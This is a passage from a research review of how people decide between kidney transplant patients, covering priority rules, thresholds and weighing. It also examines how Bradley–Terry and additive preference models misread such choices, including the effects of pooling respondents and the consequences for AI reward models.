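The one strict user in the first experiment had swapped the order of two attributes with almost equal validity. Two of the eight people in the expensive group bought nothing and guessed in more than two thirds of the rounds, so people who buy little are not always using take-the-best.

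For the third experiment, Newell and Shanks report that 75% of participants followed the rule. This is 12 of the 16 people who searched in the right order, and one of those 12 guessed in 86% of the rounds. Excluding that person leaves 11 of all 24 participants, or 46%.

Many people kept buying facts although it cost them money. In the third experiment, perfect use of take-the-best would have earned £3.50, guessing £3.00, and buying every fact £1.20. One participant bought every fact and earned 75 pence, while another, who was right equally often, always stopped at the first fact that differed between the options and earned £3.47. In the second experiment, some people said a single fact didn't make them confident enough because the company with the better facts sometimes lost.

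The third experiment included eight pairs in which the most valid attribute favoured the wrong company because the other attributes together outweighed it. For example, one company had only the most valid attribute in its favour, and the other had the remaining three. When people had to buy information about the attributes on the computer, 11 of the 24 chose as take-the-best predicts in all eight pairs. When the same people later saw the pairs on paper, with all the information visible and free, only 2 did so, although on average people still followed the most valid attribute in about half of the pairs. The paper result is the most relevant to surveys, because a survey that shows two patients side by side resembles the paper task more than the computer task.

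### Learning which rule pays

People may also change their rule as they learn what works. Newell, Weston and Shanks ran a version of the share task in which each of six facts cost a penny and a correct prediction earned 7 pence. Anyone who bought all six facts could keep at most a penny, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. Based on the last third of the rounds, the researchers concluded that 11 of the 24 participants used take-the-best, 9 weighed the evidence, and 4 answered more or less at random.

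Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, reanalysed all the rounds with a learning theory that he had developed with Otto. In this theory, each person has an expectancy q for every rule they know, and uses rule i with probability

P(i) = q(i) / (q(1) + ... + q(N)).

When a person uses a rule, the payoff is added to that rule's expectancy. The researcher cannot observe which rule the person used, so credit for a choice is split among all the rules that would have produced it.

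Rieskamp estimated that participants began with an average probability of 0.41 of using take-the-best and 0.59 of using a weighted sum, although a weighted sum was expensive to use in this task. In the theory's units, a person with these average estimates starts with expectancies of about 52 and 74. If this person uses take-the-best successfully ten times, earning 5 pence each time after paying for two facts, the expectancy for take-the-best rises to 102, and the probability of using it again becomes 102 / (102 + 74), or 58%.

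In *SSL*, Rieskamp and Otto (2006) ran four experiments to test their theory of how people learn to choose strategies. Feedback substantially improved people's judgments, and after enough practice, the rule that performed best in each experiment also predicted their answers best.

Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, similarly found that across 11 experimental conditions, people used take-the-best more the better it paid compared with a weighted sum (r = 0.83). The price of a fact was the same throughout, so reluctance to pay for facts can't alone explain the difference. But people who had settled into one rule mostly kept it when the payoffs changed, and a hint about the change had little effect.

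Participants in a moral survey get no feedback on whether they gave the kidney to the right patient, so they can't learn a priority rule from payoffs. They are more likely to rely on habit or on what they think is right. Bröder and Newell note that people's initial habit in the share experiments was to gather a lot of information and weigh it.

### What people look at, and what it costs them

A choice between two patients reveals little about how a person made it. Researchers can learn more through process tracing, which involves hiding the information and recording what the person looks at. Suppose a computer shows a table with a column for each patient and a row for each attribute, but hides each level until the person clicks on its cell. Someone who puts life years first would open the life-year cells for both patients and stop if the numbers differ. Someone who works out a score for each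 patient would be more likely to open all of patient A's cells before turning to B.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson studied preferences instead of judgments of fact, so their work is closer to the kidney case. Bröder and Newell report that, in this work, how people searched for information changed clearly under time pressure and also depended on how much the attributes differed in weight. Rieskamp and Hoffrage later found that people judging companies under time pressure looked at less information and more often compared the options one attribute at a time, as a priority rule requires.

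Payne and his colleagues explained such changes as a compromise between effort and accuracy. They measured effort by counting a rule's elementary steps, allowing for some kinds of step to be harder than others. For two patients who differ in life years, a priority rule takes three steps, because the person reads two numbers and compares them. A weighted sum of three attributes takes 17, because the person reads six levels, multiplies each by a weight, makes four additions and compares the totals. With six attributes, the weighted sum takes 35 steps, while the priority rule still takes three. On this account, people should turn to simpler rules as the number of attributes grows or time runs short, unless the loss of accuracy matters too much to them.

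The order in which people open the cells does not always identify their rule. Rieskamp points out that a person can calculate a weighted sum one attribute at a time, keep track of which option is ahead, and stop when the remaining attributes can no longer change the result. If three yes/no attributes have weights of 4, 2 and 1, this person stops at the first difference, as someone with a strict priority order would. People may also look at information and then not use it.

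Bröder and Newell doubt that weighing takes much effort in small problems. In one experiment, Bröder and Schiffer had half of the participants count the nines in a stream of digits while choosing between shares. Only 26% of the distracted participants used take-the-best, compared with 60% of the undistracted ones. If weighing were the harder strategy, the distraction should have made take-the-best more common. Take-the-best paid slightly better in this task, and Bröder and Newell think the distraction kept people from noticing. In other experiments where take-the-best had an advantage, its users scored slightly higher on intelligence tests. They think the demanding part is working out which rule to use.

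The result was different when people had to rely on memory. In another experiment, participants learned details about the suspects in an invented crime and later judged which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. A distracting task made take-the-best more common, apparently because recalling details takes more effort than reading them from a screen. Bröder and Newell's conclusions also apply only to fairly small problems, with at most three options and six attributes, nearly all of them yes/no. Weighing could be harder with longer lists or finer scales.

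A much larger process-tracing study, *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, suggests that both kinds of rule can be sensible. The researchers used an automatic method to find strategies that make good use of limited mental effort, and it found both take-the-best and the weighted sum. They tested the method's predictions in an experiment with more than 2,300 people.

People may not divide into users and non-users of these rules. Bröder and Newell discuss an alternative in which everyone gathers evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. Someone who requires little evidence stops at the first difference, and someone who requires a lot looks at everything. The share of "users" then depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. They concluded that the data did not clearly favour either account. In the six-fact experiment, for example, a third of the participants always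 stopped at the first difference, but the others also did so in 70% of the rounds.

### Twenty people explain their kidney decisions

The share experiments paid participants for correct answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* instead reports interviews with 20 members of the US public about decisions that have no agreed correct answer. Participants imagined being on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which attributes should count and then talked through three pairs of patients. The descriptions gave life years gained, years on the waiting list, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, and serious past crimes.

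For the first pair, the researchers chose two attributes that the participant had called relevant and made each favour a different patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study, in which many people had changed their answers to them over time. The 20 participants were also split on these pairs, with 14 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

| What participants described | Number out of 20 | Example |
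|---|---|---|
| A cutoff or other nonlinear effect | 10 | Having any dependents matters, but not how many |
| Dismissing a small difference on a relevant attribute | 7 | A two-year difference in waiting is too small to count |
| Settling a hard case by one attribute | 8 | Choosing the patient who would gain more life years |
| Counting points | 4 | One point for each attribute in a patient's favour, and more for important ones |

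These groups overlap. Five people both dismissed small differences and settled a hard case by one attribute, since ignoring small differences may leave only one attribute to consider. Some individuals also combined rules that look incompatible. One participant considered dependents only if the life-year figures were "close", as in a lexicographic semiorder, but the researchers also list this person among the four who counted points. Another counted points for one pair, then used the most important attribute to break a tie in the next.

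People can also rely on one attribute for different reasons. In the third pair, one patient had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while the other had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant found the choice very difficult and decided based on life years. Another thought the advantages on each side cancelled out, so they chose the patient who had waited longer. The first answer resembles a priority for life years, while the second participant seems to have weighed everything and used waiting time only to break the tie.

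Some of the cutoffs may have come from the interview. The researchers told everyone that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and four participants used this range to decide when waiting time should matter. Other participants made the importance of one attribute depend on another. For example, two said that child dependents should count only if the children, or the patient, were young.

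After the three pairs, participants rated how well five descriptions fitted their way of deciding. Most people gave the highest ratings to weighting the attributes and following if-then rules, and many chose weighting as the best description. When the interviewers asked about the weights, participants could say which attributes mattered more but could not give precise numbers. We would expect this from someone who makes trade-offs without calculating, but someone with a strict priority order might also say that life years carry more weight than waiting time.

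### How far to trust the explanations

People can sometimes describe their own rule accurately. In the second and third experiments by Newell and Shanks, 31 of 36 participants correctly reported whether they mostly followed take-the-best. But they only had to report what they had done, such as whether they kept buying facts after finding one that distinguished the options. People have more difficulty observing how they weigh reasons for and against a patient, and three decisions per person are too few to check their explanations well.

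Asking for reasons could also change the decision. If people turn to easily justified attributes when they are torn, as Slovic suggested, having to explain a choice aloud might encourage them to base it on one attribute. Many interviewees also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

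The interviews are more useful for showing which rules people might be using and why. One participant treated one and two dependents alike because the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. A choice could show that the second dependent made no difference, but not why. Explanations like this can also help researchers choose what to test next, such as a comparison between a patient with one dependent and a patient with four.

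Twenty interviews are too few to measure how common these rules are. Even if the participants were a random sample of the public, finding cutoffs or other nonlinear effects in 10 of them would be compatible with a true share from about 27% to 73%.

### A rough estimate

When a survey shows two patients with all their attributes visible, probably only a minority of people follow one strict priority order for every pair. This guess is based on the eight pairs that Newell and Shanks showed on paper and on people's tendency to start by weighing attributes, so it assumes that people treat preferences somewhat like facts. Single decisions that depend on one attribute are probably much more common, because a person who usually makes trade-offs may still decide this way when the attributes conflict. Cutoffs and ignored differences may be at least as common, although the evidence about choices between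 patients is mostly what people said in interviews.

People seem to use these rules more under some kinds of difficulty but not others. Time pressure, expensive information and reliance on memory all encourage people to stop early, and the interviewees turned to a single attribute when the choice was hard. But a distracting task made people use the rules less when the information stayed on the screen. We should therefore expect the same person to use different rules in different surveys, and perhaps within one survey. For example, someone might ignore a two-year difference in waiting, count dependents only as none or some, and trade off the remaining differences.

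## Why the same choices fit several rules

To count how many people follow a priority rule, we have to distinguish it from other rules, usually from choices alone because most surveys record nothing else. A rule is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Sometimes a survey is too short to distinguish two rules, and asking more questions would be enough. But two rules can also predict the same choice on every question the survey could contain, in which case more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

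### One pair out of 28

Four hypothetical people answer all of the same 28 pairs without mistakes, choosing between patients described by three yes/no attributes: a large gain in life years, a long wait, and having dependents. One follows a strict priority order, with life years first and dependents last. Two add up points, one with weights of 4, 2 and 1 and the other with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The fourth counts how many attributes favour each patient and, if the counts are equal, chooses by the most important attribute on which the patients differ.

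As before, the two rules disagree on only one pair, in which one option has only a large gain and the other has both a long wait and dependents. This is a diagnostic pair, meaning a pair on which two candidate rules predict different choices.

| How the person chooses | Large gain alone | Long wait and dependents | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority order | Better on the top attribute | – | The patient with the large gain |
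| Weights of 4, 2 and 1 | 4 | 3 | The patient with the large gain |
| Weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | The patient with the long wait and dependents |
| Counting advantages | 1 | 2 | The patient with the long wait and dependents |

The diagnostic pair divides the four people into two groups of two, and the people within each group give the same 28 answers. Any positive weights that decrease from life years to waiting to dependents, and produce no exact tie, lead to one of these two sets of answers. Even a survey that covers all 28 pairs and records every answer without error therefore cannot distinguish a person who weighs attributes from one who counts them, or a strict priority order from steep weights.

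A shorter survey of ten pairs drawn at random from the 28 leaves out the diagnostic pair 64% of the time, and then all four people give identical answers. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers the true choice probabilities if those probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form, but their guarantee covers only the pairs in the data.

### What a logistic learner does with perfect answers

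Suppose a program uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a linear utility to the 28 answers of the person with the strict priority order. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the patient that person chose has the higher utility in every pair. But the formula still gives the other patient some probability of being chosen, so the probability of all 28 answers together is only 3.7%. Doubling the weights makes each answer more probable.

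| Weights | Probability of all 28 answers |
|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 3.7% |
| 8, 4, 2 | 36% |
| 12, 6, 3 | 70% |
| 16, 8, 4 | 88% |
| 20, 10, 5 | 95% |

The probability approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the likelihood has no maximum. Statisticians call this separation. It occurs whenever some set of weights gives the chosen option the higher score in every pair, because multiplying those weights by a larger number always improves the fit. The program stops after a fixed number of steps or penalizes large weights, so the size of the weights it reports depends on the number of steps or the strength of the penalty.

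The weights grow without limit, but the ratios between them converge. Once the weights are large, a pair with a score gap of g adds about exp(−g) to the sum that the program minimises, so the pairs with the smallest gap soon make up most of it. With weights of 12, 6 and 3, the seven pairs with the smallest gap already account for 96% of the sum. If we fix the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²), at a large value, the best fit makes the smallest gap as large as possible. This is the maximum-margin solution. The program approaches it if we gradually relax a penalty on the squared length, or if we use no penalty and the program improves the weights in small steps by gradient descent.

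We can find this solution by requiring every gap to be at least one point and looking for the shortest weights that satisfy this. Having dependents must be worth at least 1 point. A long wait must be worth at least a point more than dependents, so at least 2. A large gain must be worth at least a point more than a long wait and dependents together, so at least 4. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 meet all three minimums exactly, so they are the shortest.

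Without the diagnostic pair, a large gain only has to outweigh a long wait alone, and 3 points are enough for that. The ratios then tend toward 3:2:1, which would make the diagnostic pair an exact tie, 3 points against 2 + 1.

| Person who answers without mistakes | Ratios from all 28 pairs | Ratios without the diagnostic pair |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority order, or weights of 4, 2 and 1 | 4:2:1 | 3:2:1 |
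| Weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, or counting advantages | 4:3:2 | 3:2:1 |

The program doesn't recover the weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 even from all 28 answers. It finds the shortest weights that reproduce this person's choices, which are in the ratio 4:3:2, or 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22 when rescaled to add up to 1.

The tie also results from the fitting method. If the survey asks each of the other 27 pairs once, the predicted probability that the patient with the large gain wins the diagnostic pair approaches one half. If it asks the four pairs that differ only in dependents twice and the rest once, and the person gives the same answers, the ratios of the weights still tend to 3:2:1. But the weight on a large gain ends up about 0.69 points below the sum of the other two. That shortfall is tiny compared with the weights, but it lowers the predicted probability to one third.

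### The size of the weights and the level of noise

Real answers contain mistakes, which usually stop the weights from growing without limit. Mistakes also create an ambiguity, because the choice probabilities depend only on the consistency parameter β times the gap between the scores. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 with β = 1 give exactly the same probabilities as weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 with β = 10, so no set of choices can separate how much someone cares from how carefully they answer.

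Researchers deal with this by fixing one of the two quantities. *Incorporating discontinuous preferences into the analysis of discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa, 2007) analysed a survey of 600 people about improvements to the Irish countryside. To find out whether respondents who said they had ignored certain attributes also answered less consistently, the researchers set everyone else's consistency to 1 and estimated this group's consistency relative to it. This works only because the model gives both groups the same weight on any attribute they consider. If weights and consistency could both differ freely between the groups, the data could not separate the effects of the two.

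The frequency of a person's mistakes can also reveal their weights, which error-free choices may not. Suppose the weights are 1.6 for a large gain, 1.4 for a long wait and 1.0 for dependents, in the same ratios as 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Against a patient with none of the three attributes, this person chooses a patient with only a large gain 83% of the time, one with only a long wait 80% of the time, and one with only dependents 73% of the time. With enough repetitions, a program can estimate the weights from these frequencies. It can then predict that the person will choose the patient with the large gain in the diagnostic pair 31% of the time, even if the survey never included that pair.

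That prediction depends on an assumption about why people make mistakes. Someone with a strict priority order might press the wrong button in 20% of all pairs, however clear the choice. When two patients differ on only one attribute, this person would choose the better one 80% of the time, whichever attribute it is. From those pairs alone, the program would infer three equal weights and predict that this person chooses the patient with the large gain in 20% of diagnostic pairs, when the true figure is 80%.

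### People who always follow one attribute

Economists use similar surveys to estimate how much people value shorter journeys, better health services or unspoilt landscapes. They have found that some respondents always choose the option that is better on a particular attribute. In *Non-Trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, Hess, Rose and Polak (2010) counted such respondents in four transport surveys. In *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, Scott (2002) looked for them among parents surveyed about seeing a doctor at night or at weekends.

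| Survey | People | Always chose the best option on one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Routes, Denmark | 2,197 | Cost 16%, travel time 6% |
| Car or bus against a new tram, South Yorkshire | 296 | Cost 25%, time spent waiting or looking for parking 14% |
| Toll roads, Australia, first survey: commuters | 243 | Toll 12% |
| The same survey: other travellers | 223 | Toll 22% |
| Toll roads, Australia, second survey: commuters | 304 | Toll 41%, predictable travel time 22% |
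| The same survey: other travellers | 269 | Toll 48%, predictable travel time 26% |
| Out-of-hours doctors | 3,891 | Whether the doctor seemed to listen 58%, waiting time 10%, a doctor from their own practice 7% |

When a survey has more than two attributes, the shares of respondents who seem to follow each one can overlap, because the cheapest option may also be the quickest to reach. Some respondents in the doctors survey also did not rank the attribute they seemed to follow as the most important. Using a stricter definition, Scott concluded that 45% had a dominant preference.

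Some of these people may really have a strict priority, while others may never have seen an offer good enough to change their choice. In the Danish survey, each choice set a price on an hour of travel time. People who took the faster route showed that an hour was worth at least that price to them, and people who took the cheaper route showed that it was worth no more. As Hess and colleagues note, the choices of someone who always takes the faster route therefore give a minimum value but no maximum. In the kidney case, suppose every pair offers one, two or three extra years of waiting for each life year lost. A person who always chooses the larger gain might give up a year of life for four extra years of waiting, or only for forty, or never.

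People who make trade-offs can also produce these patterns by chance. Rouwendal and Blaeij show in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis* that they are compatible with the logit model, of which Bradley–Terry is the two-option case. For example, someone who has an 80% chance of taking the cheaper route each time has a 17% chance of taking it in all eight choices. With 16 choices, the chance falls to 3%.

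Another possibility is that tired or bored respondents simplify the task by reading only one line of each description. Scott found that dominant preferences depended partly on how complex the choices were and partly on people's past experience.

People may also answer in protest. Hess and colleagues suggest that some people object to road tolls on principle and would never choose a toll road, however much time it saved. Others may hope that their answers will influence policy. In a kidney survey, someone who thinks it unfair to judge patients by life expectancy might choose by waiting time in every pair, and their answers would look just like those of someone who considers waiting time the most important attribute.

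The toll-road surveys suggest that these shares do not measure a fixed trait. The share of commuters who always chose the lowest toll was more than three times as high in the second survey as in the first, although the second differed mainly in covering another area and adding one attribute.

Asking people how they made their choices helps to identify the rule they used, but doesn't settle it. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007) found in three sets of travel data that people who always followed one attribute were more likely than others to say it had been decisive. However, Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, notes that studies have repeatedly found nonzero weights on attributes that people said they had ignored. People may also ignore an attribute in a survey even though they value it. Campbell and colleagues point out that people who ignored the cost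 would almost certainly still prefer to pay less for the same thing, so the costs in the survey may have been too small to affect their choices.

Strict refusals to trade look rarer when researchers test them in more than one way. In *Lexicographic preference in biodiversity valuation*, Veisten, Navrud and Valen (2006) found very few people who consistently put biodiversity first and were clearly reluctant to trade it for anything else. These people were willing to pay more than a comparison group, both hypothetically and with real money. This result fits a high exchange rate between biodiversity and money at least as well as it fits a strict priority for biodiversity.

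Some researchers delete respondents who always choose the best option on one attribute before fitting a model, which can change the results considerably. In the Danish data, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was 38 kroner. It rose to 56 when Hess and colleagues removed the people who always chose the cheapest route, and fell to 28 when they instead removed those who always chose the fastest. Lancsar and Louviere (2006) warn in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments* that deletion may discard valid preferences and bias the sample.

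Keeping only people whose answers never contradict each other also biases the sample, but in the opposite direction. In a survey with two attributes, anyone who always follows one of them is automatically consistent. Such people made up 22% of the Danish sample but 47% of its consistent respondents.

### Hard pairs and changed answers

A survey that includes the diagnostic pair may still fail to identify the rule, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. The pairs that best distinguish between rules are often the ones people find hard. For someone with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the options in the diagnostic pair differ by one point. No pair in the survey has a smaller gap, so Bradley–Terry predicts at least as many mistakes there as on any other pair.

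Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their minds about kidney patients. They asked participants to complete up to ten sessions of 60 pairs each over two weeks, and analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. Six pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers varied the order of the attributes and which patient was on the left to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

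Stability here means the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated pair, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for three pairs that divided participants. In one of the divisive pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited 5 years. The second would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents and had waited 3 years. The patients also differed in weight and expected working hours. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, and average stability was 86%. If someone with exactly that stability answered the pair twice independently, there would be about a 24% chance that their answers differed. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

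Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On the divisive pairs, people took longer over their less frequent answer. For the pair just described, they averaged 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. The number of differences between patients does not seem to explain the changes either, because the patients in one of the pairs with 99% stability differed on all five attributes, as they did in the divisive pairs.

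Answers were less stable when a person's fitted scores for the two patients were close. This result is partly circular, because Boerstler and colleagues estimated those scores from all of the person's answers, including the repeated ones. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the model will give both patients similar scores. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 404 people over three to five sessions, avoided this problem by estimating the scores only from pairs that were not repeated. Close scores still went with unstable answers. On average, people changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the attributes conflicted more.

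Some changes in people's answers may be more than noise. In the interview study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, two participants changed their opinion on whether dependents should matter when interviewers asked for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer attributes in later sessions. Data combined across sessions may therefore reflect one rule at the beginning and a simpler one at the end.

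Even a person who always used the same rule would be hard to model accurately from 60 pairs. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a person who followed a strict priority order without mistakes, fitted a separate model to each session, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair. On average, models from different sessions agreed on only 88% to 90% of pairs, compared with 80% to 85% for real participants. The researchers take the difference as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next, but occasional mistakes by a person with a fixed rule would also lower agreement.

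### Questions that could separate the rules

With yes/no attributes, steep enough weights produce the same choices as a strict priority order, so a survey needs attributes with a wide range of levels to tell the two apart. It could set one extra year of life against 5, 10, 20 and then 40 extra years of waiting. If the person reliably switches at some point, they have no strict priority for life years, and the switching point gives their approximate exchange rate. If they never switch, we learn only that they value a year of life more than 40 years of waiting, and testing longer waits could not prove that the priority is strict.

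Cairns and van der Pol (2004), in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, suggest that people who seem unwilling to trade may not have been offered trade-offs they would accept, and propose repeated follow-up questions. But Hess and colleagues warn that offers can become too large for people to take seriously. A 40-year wait for a kidney, for example, would be hard to believe because few patients wait that long.

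A survey can reach the same exchange rates by making the difference in life years smaller. Comparing one month of life with 20 years of waiting gives a rate of 240 years of waiting per year of life. But a person may ignore one month because it falls below their difference threshold, even if they would never give up a full year.

Comparisons that vary the size of the difference can separate these cases. Someone with a linear utility who needs 40 extra years of waiting to give up a year of life should need a little over three years to give up a month. Someone with a threshold of six months would give up the month for any extra waiting, but would not give up the year for any amount.

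Repeating the diagnostic pair reduces the effect of occasional mistakes. Suppose a person with a strict priority order chooses the patient with the large gain 90% of the time, while a person with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 does so 45% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts. In a single comparison, the first person is only twice as likely as the second to choose that patient. If the answers are independent, the first person has a 59% chance of choosing that patient five times out of five, and the second has a 2% chance. Spreading the repetitions over several sessions makes people less likely to answer from memory. Repeating some easy pairs shows how often a person makes mistakes when the choice is clear.

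Finally, the survey should test preferential independence by changing a level that both patients share. It could offer the same choice between a larger gain and a longer wait twice, first when neither patient has dependents and then when both have three. If respondents reliably switched their choice, that would rule out additive utilities, strict priority orders and lexicographic semiorders, but not conjunctive rules or scores in which the attributes interact. The diagnostic pair among the 28 can't be used for this test because its two patients differ on all three attributes, but adding a fourth attribute would give them a level to share. Researchers have to include such matched pairs deliberately, because a survey that draws every level at random will rarely contain two pairs that are identical except for a shared level.

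## What an additive learner infers from a person who uses such a rule

Few surveys include the wide ranges and matched pairs that would reveal a priority or threshold rule, so programs often fit an additive utility to the answers of people who don't choose additively. This is misspecification, which means fitting a class of models that does not contain the process that produced the data.

### Equal scores for a cycle

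In the earlier example, a person who ignores gaps of less than five life years chooses patient A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose a program fits a Bradley–Terry model, with a separate score for each patient, to data in which each of these pairs appears equally often. The best fit makes each patient's expected number of wins equal to the actual number. Every patient wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score. The model therefore predicts an even chance for every pair, even though the person always chooses the same patient from each pair.

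A linear utility can produce the same tie. The gain rises by three years and the wait falls by two from A to B, and again from B to C, so the scores are equal if three life years are worth two years of waiting, or if both weights are zero.

The tie disappears if the survey shows one pair more often than the others. If C and A appear together twice as often as each other pair, the model ranks C first, B second and A last. It predicts that the person will choose C over A 70% of the time, and B over A and C over B 60% of the time each, although this person always chooses A over B and B over C. If the survey instead repeats the choice between A and B, the model ranks A first. The person follows the same rule in both surveys, so the rankings differ only because the surveys repeated different pairs.

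Pukdee and colleagues prove a general result that explains this. Let p be the true probability that a person chooses one option from a pair, and q the probability that the model predicts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch:

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The mismatch is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. With unlimited data, fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimises the average mismatch, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the model is true, the mismatch can reach zero for every pair, so the weights don't matter. Otherwise, reducing the mismatch on one pair can increase it on another, and the weights determine which pairs the model fits well.

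*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* describes another definition of the closest fit, a projection of the log-odds, which finds the scores whose gaps are closest, by least squares, to the log-odds of each choice. Its unweighted form gives A, B and C equal scores even if the survey repeats one pair, as long as the person makes mistakes equally often on all three pairs.

More data does not remove the error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices among 16 items, first with probabilities that followed the Bradley–Terry model and then with probabilities altered to violate it while keeping the same best-fitting scores. When they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was true, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it was false. The learned scores approached the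 same values in both cases, so a researcher who saw them stabilize would have no reason to suspect the model.

### An exchange rate that is wrong on both sides of a cutoff

A conjunctive rule causes a different error. The person in the earlier example gives priority to patients who would gain at least five life years and have waited at least three years. If that doesn't decide between two patients, the person gives the kidney to the one with more dependents.

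Suppose each pair in a survey compares a patient who would gain 8 years and has no dependents with one who would gain 4 years and has one, two or three dependents. Both patients have waited four years in half of the pairs and one year in the other half. As with patients D and E earlier, the respondent always gives the kidney to the first patient when both have waited four years, and to the second when both have waited one year.

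In an additive utility, the shared wait cancels, so the program sees an even split for each number of dependents. If the survey shows one, two and three dependents equally often, the best fit puts the tie in the middle and makes four extra life years worth two dependents. (The survey also needs some pairs that differ only in dependents, to show that having more of them counts in a patient's favour.)

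This rate is wrong whether or not the patients have waited long enough. After a four-year wait, the learned utility favours a patient with three dependents who misses the life-year cutoff, although for this person no number of dependents makes up for missing it. After a one-year wait, it favours the patient who would gain more life years over the patient with a single dependent, although this person would choose the patient with the dependent. The rate also depends on the survey. If the survey had used patients with three, four and five dependents instead, four life years would appear to be worth four dependents.

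### When one attribute decides every answer

Suppose that in every pair in a survey, one patient would gain five more life years than the other, who has waited four years longer. Three people always choose the patient who would gain more life years. One gives life years strict priority, one uses a difference threshold of five years, and one uses the additive weights from the first example, where a life year is worth two years of waiting.

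If the weights are unrestricted, the program can give waiting a negative weight. The chosen patient has always waited less, so subtracting points for waiting makes each answer more probable. A program that starts with weights of zero and improves them in small steps arrives at weights in the ratio 5 to −4. It would then choose the patient who had waited less when two patients had equal gains, and none of the three people would agree with that choice. If the program does not allow negative weights, waiting gets a weight of zero, and patients with equal gains tie.

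The three people would also disagree on new cases. If one patient would gain one more year of life than the other, but the other had waited six years longer, the first person would choose the patient with the larger gain and the other two would choose the patient who had waited longer. The survey contains no information about this choice because life years decided every answer. The learned weights still predict a choice, but that prediction comes entirely from the fitting method and any restrictions on the weights.

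### Pooling people with different priorities

Many programs combine answers from different people before fitting a utility. Suppose 60% of people rank life years first and waiting time second, and the other 40% do the reverse. Whenever one patient would gain more life years and the other has waited longer, 60% choose the patient with the larger gain, whether the difference is one year or fifty.

A survey describes four patients, one for each combination of a 10- or 15-year gain and a 2- or 6-year wait, and asks about all six pairs equally often. Suppose 60% of respondents put the larger gain first and 40% put the longer wait first. To keep the fitted weights finite, suppose also that everyone picks the patient their own rule ranks lower 10% of the time. When one patient would gain more and the other has waited longer, the share choosing the larger gain is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%.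 A linear utility fitted to the pooled answers predicts them quite well.

| What differs between the patients | Chosen patient | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years only | Larger gain | 90% | 88% |
| Waiting only | Longer wait | 90% | 85% |
| Both, in the same patient's favour | Better on both | 90% | 98% |
| Both, in opposite directions | Larger gain | 58% | 55% |

Nobody in this population would trade life years for years waited at any exchange rate. But the fitted weights are 0.39 per life year and 0.43 per year waited, which makes a year of life appear to be worth 0.9 years of waiting.

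Suppose the researcher changes the longer wait from 6 years to 12. Nobody's answer changes, because these people look only at which patient has waited longer. The program must therefore give the ten-year gap the same number of points as it gave the four-year gap, so the weight on waiting falls to 0.17. Changing the survey has raised the apparent value of a year of life to 2.25 years of waiting.

Predictions outside the range of the survey can be far off. When the choice is between one extra year of life and ten extra years of waiting, the weights from the first survey predict that 2% of people will choose the larger gain, and those from the second predict 21%. The actual share is still 58%.

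Pooling can also reverse a majority's preference, even if every option has its own score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when answers depend on something the program cannot observe, such as who is answering, Bradley–Terry learning ranks options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the number of other options a voter ranks below it, averaged over the voters. The same 60:40 population illustrates this, assuming now that people answer without mistakes.

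| Patient | Life years gained | Years waited | Place for the 60% | Place for the 40% | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 15 | 2 | First | Third | 1.2 |
| K | 14 | 6 | Second | First | 1.4 |
| L | 13 | 4 | Third | Second | 0.4 |

Most people prefer J to both K and L, but K gets the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that J beats K only 42% of the time. If the survey left out L, J would come first. Including L raises K's score because everyone prefers K to L, whereas 40% of people prefer L to J.

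Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, review similar results for reward models that score responses by a weighted sum of features. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a model can contradict a unanimous or majority preference. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, later work found that polynomials of limited degree don't solve the problem. Balanced coverage of the possible comparisons protects unanimous preferences but not majority ones.

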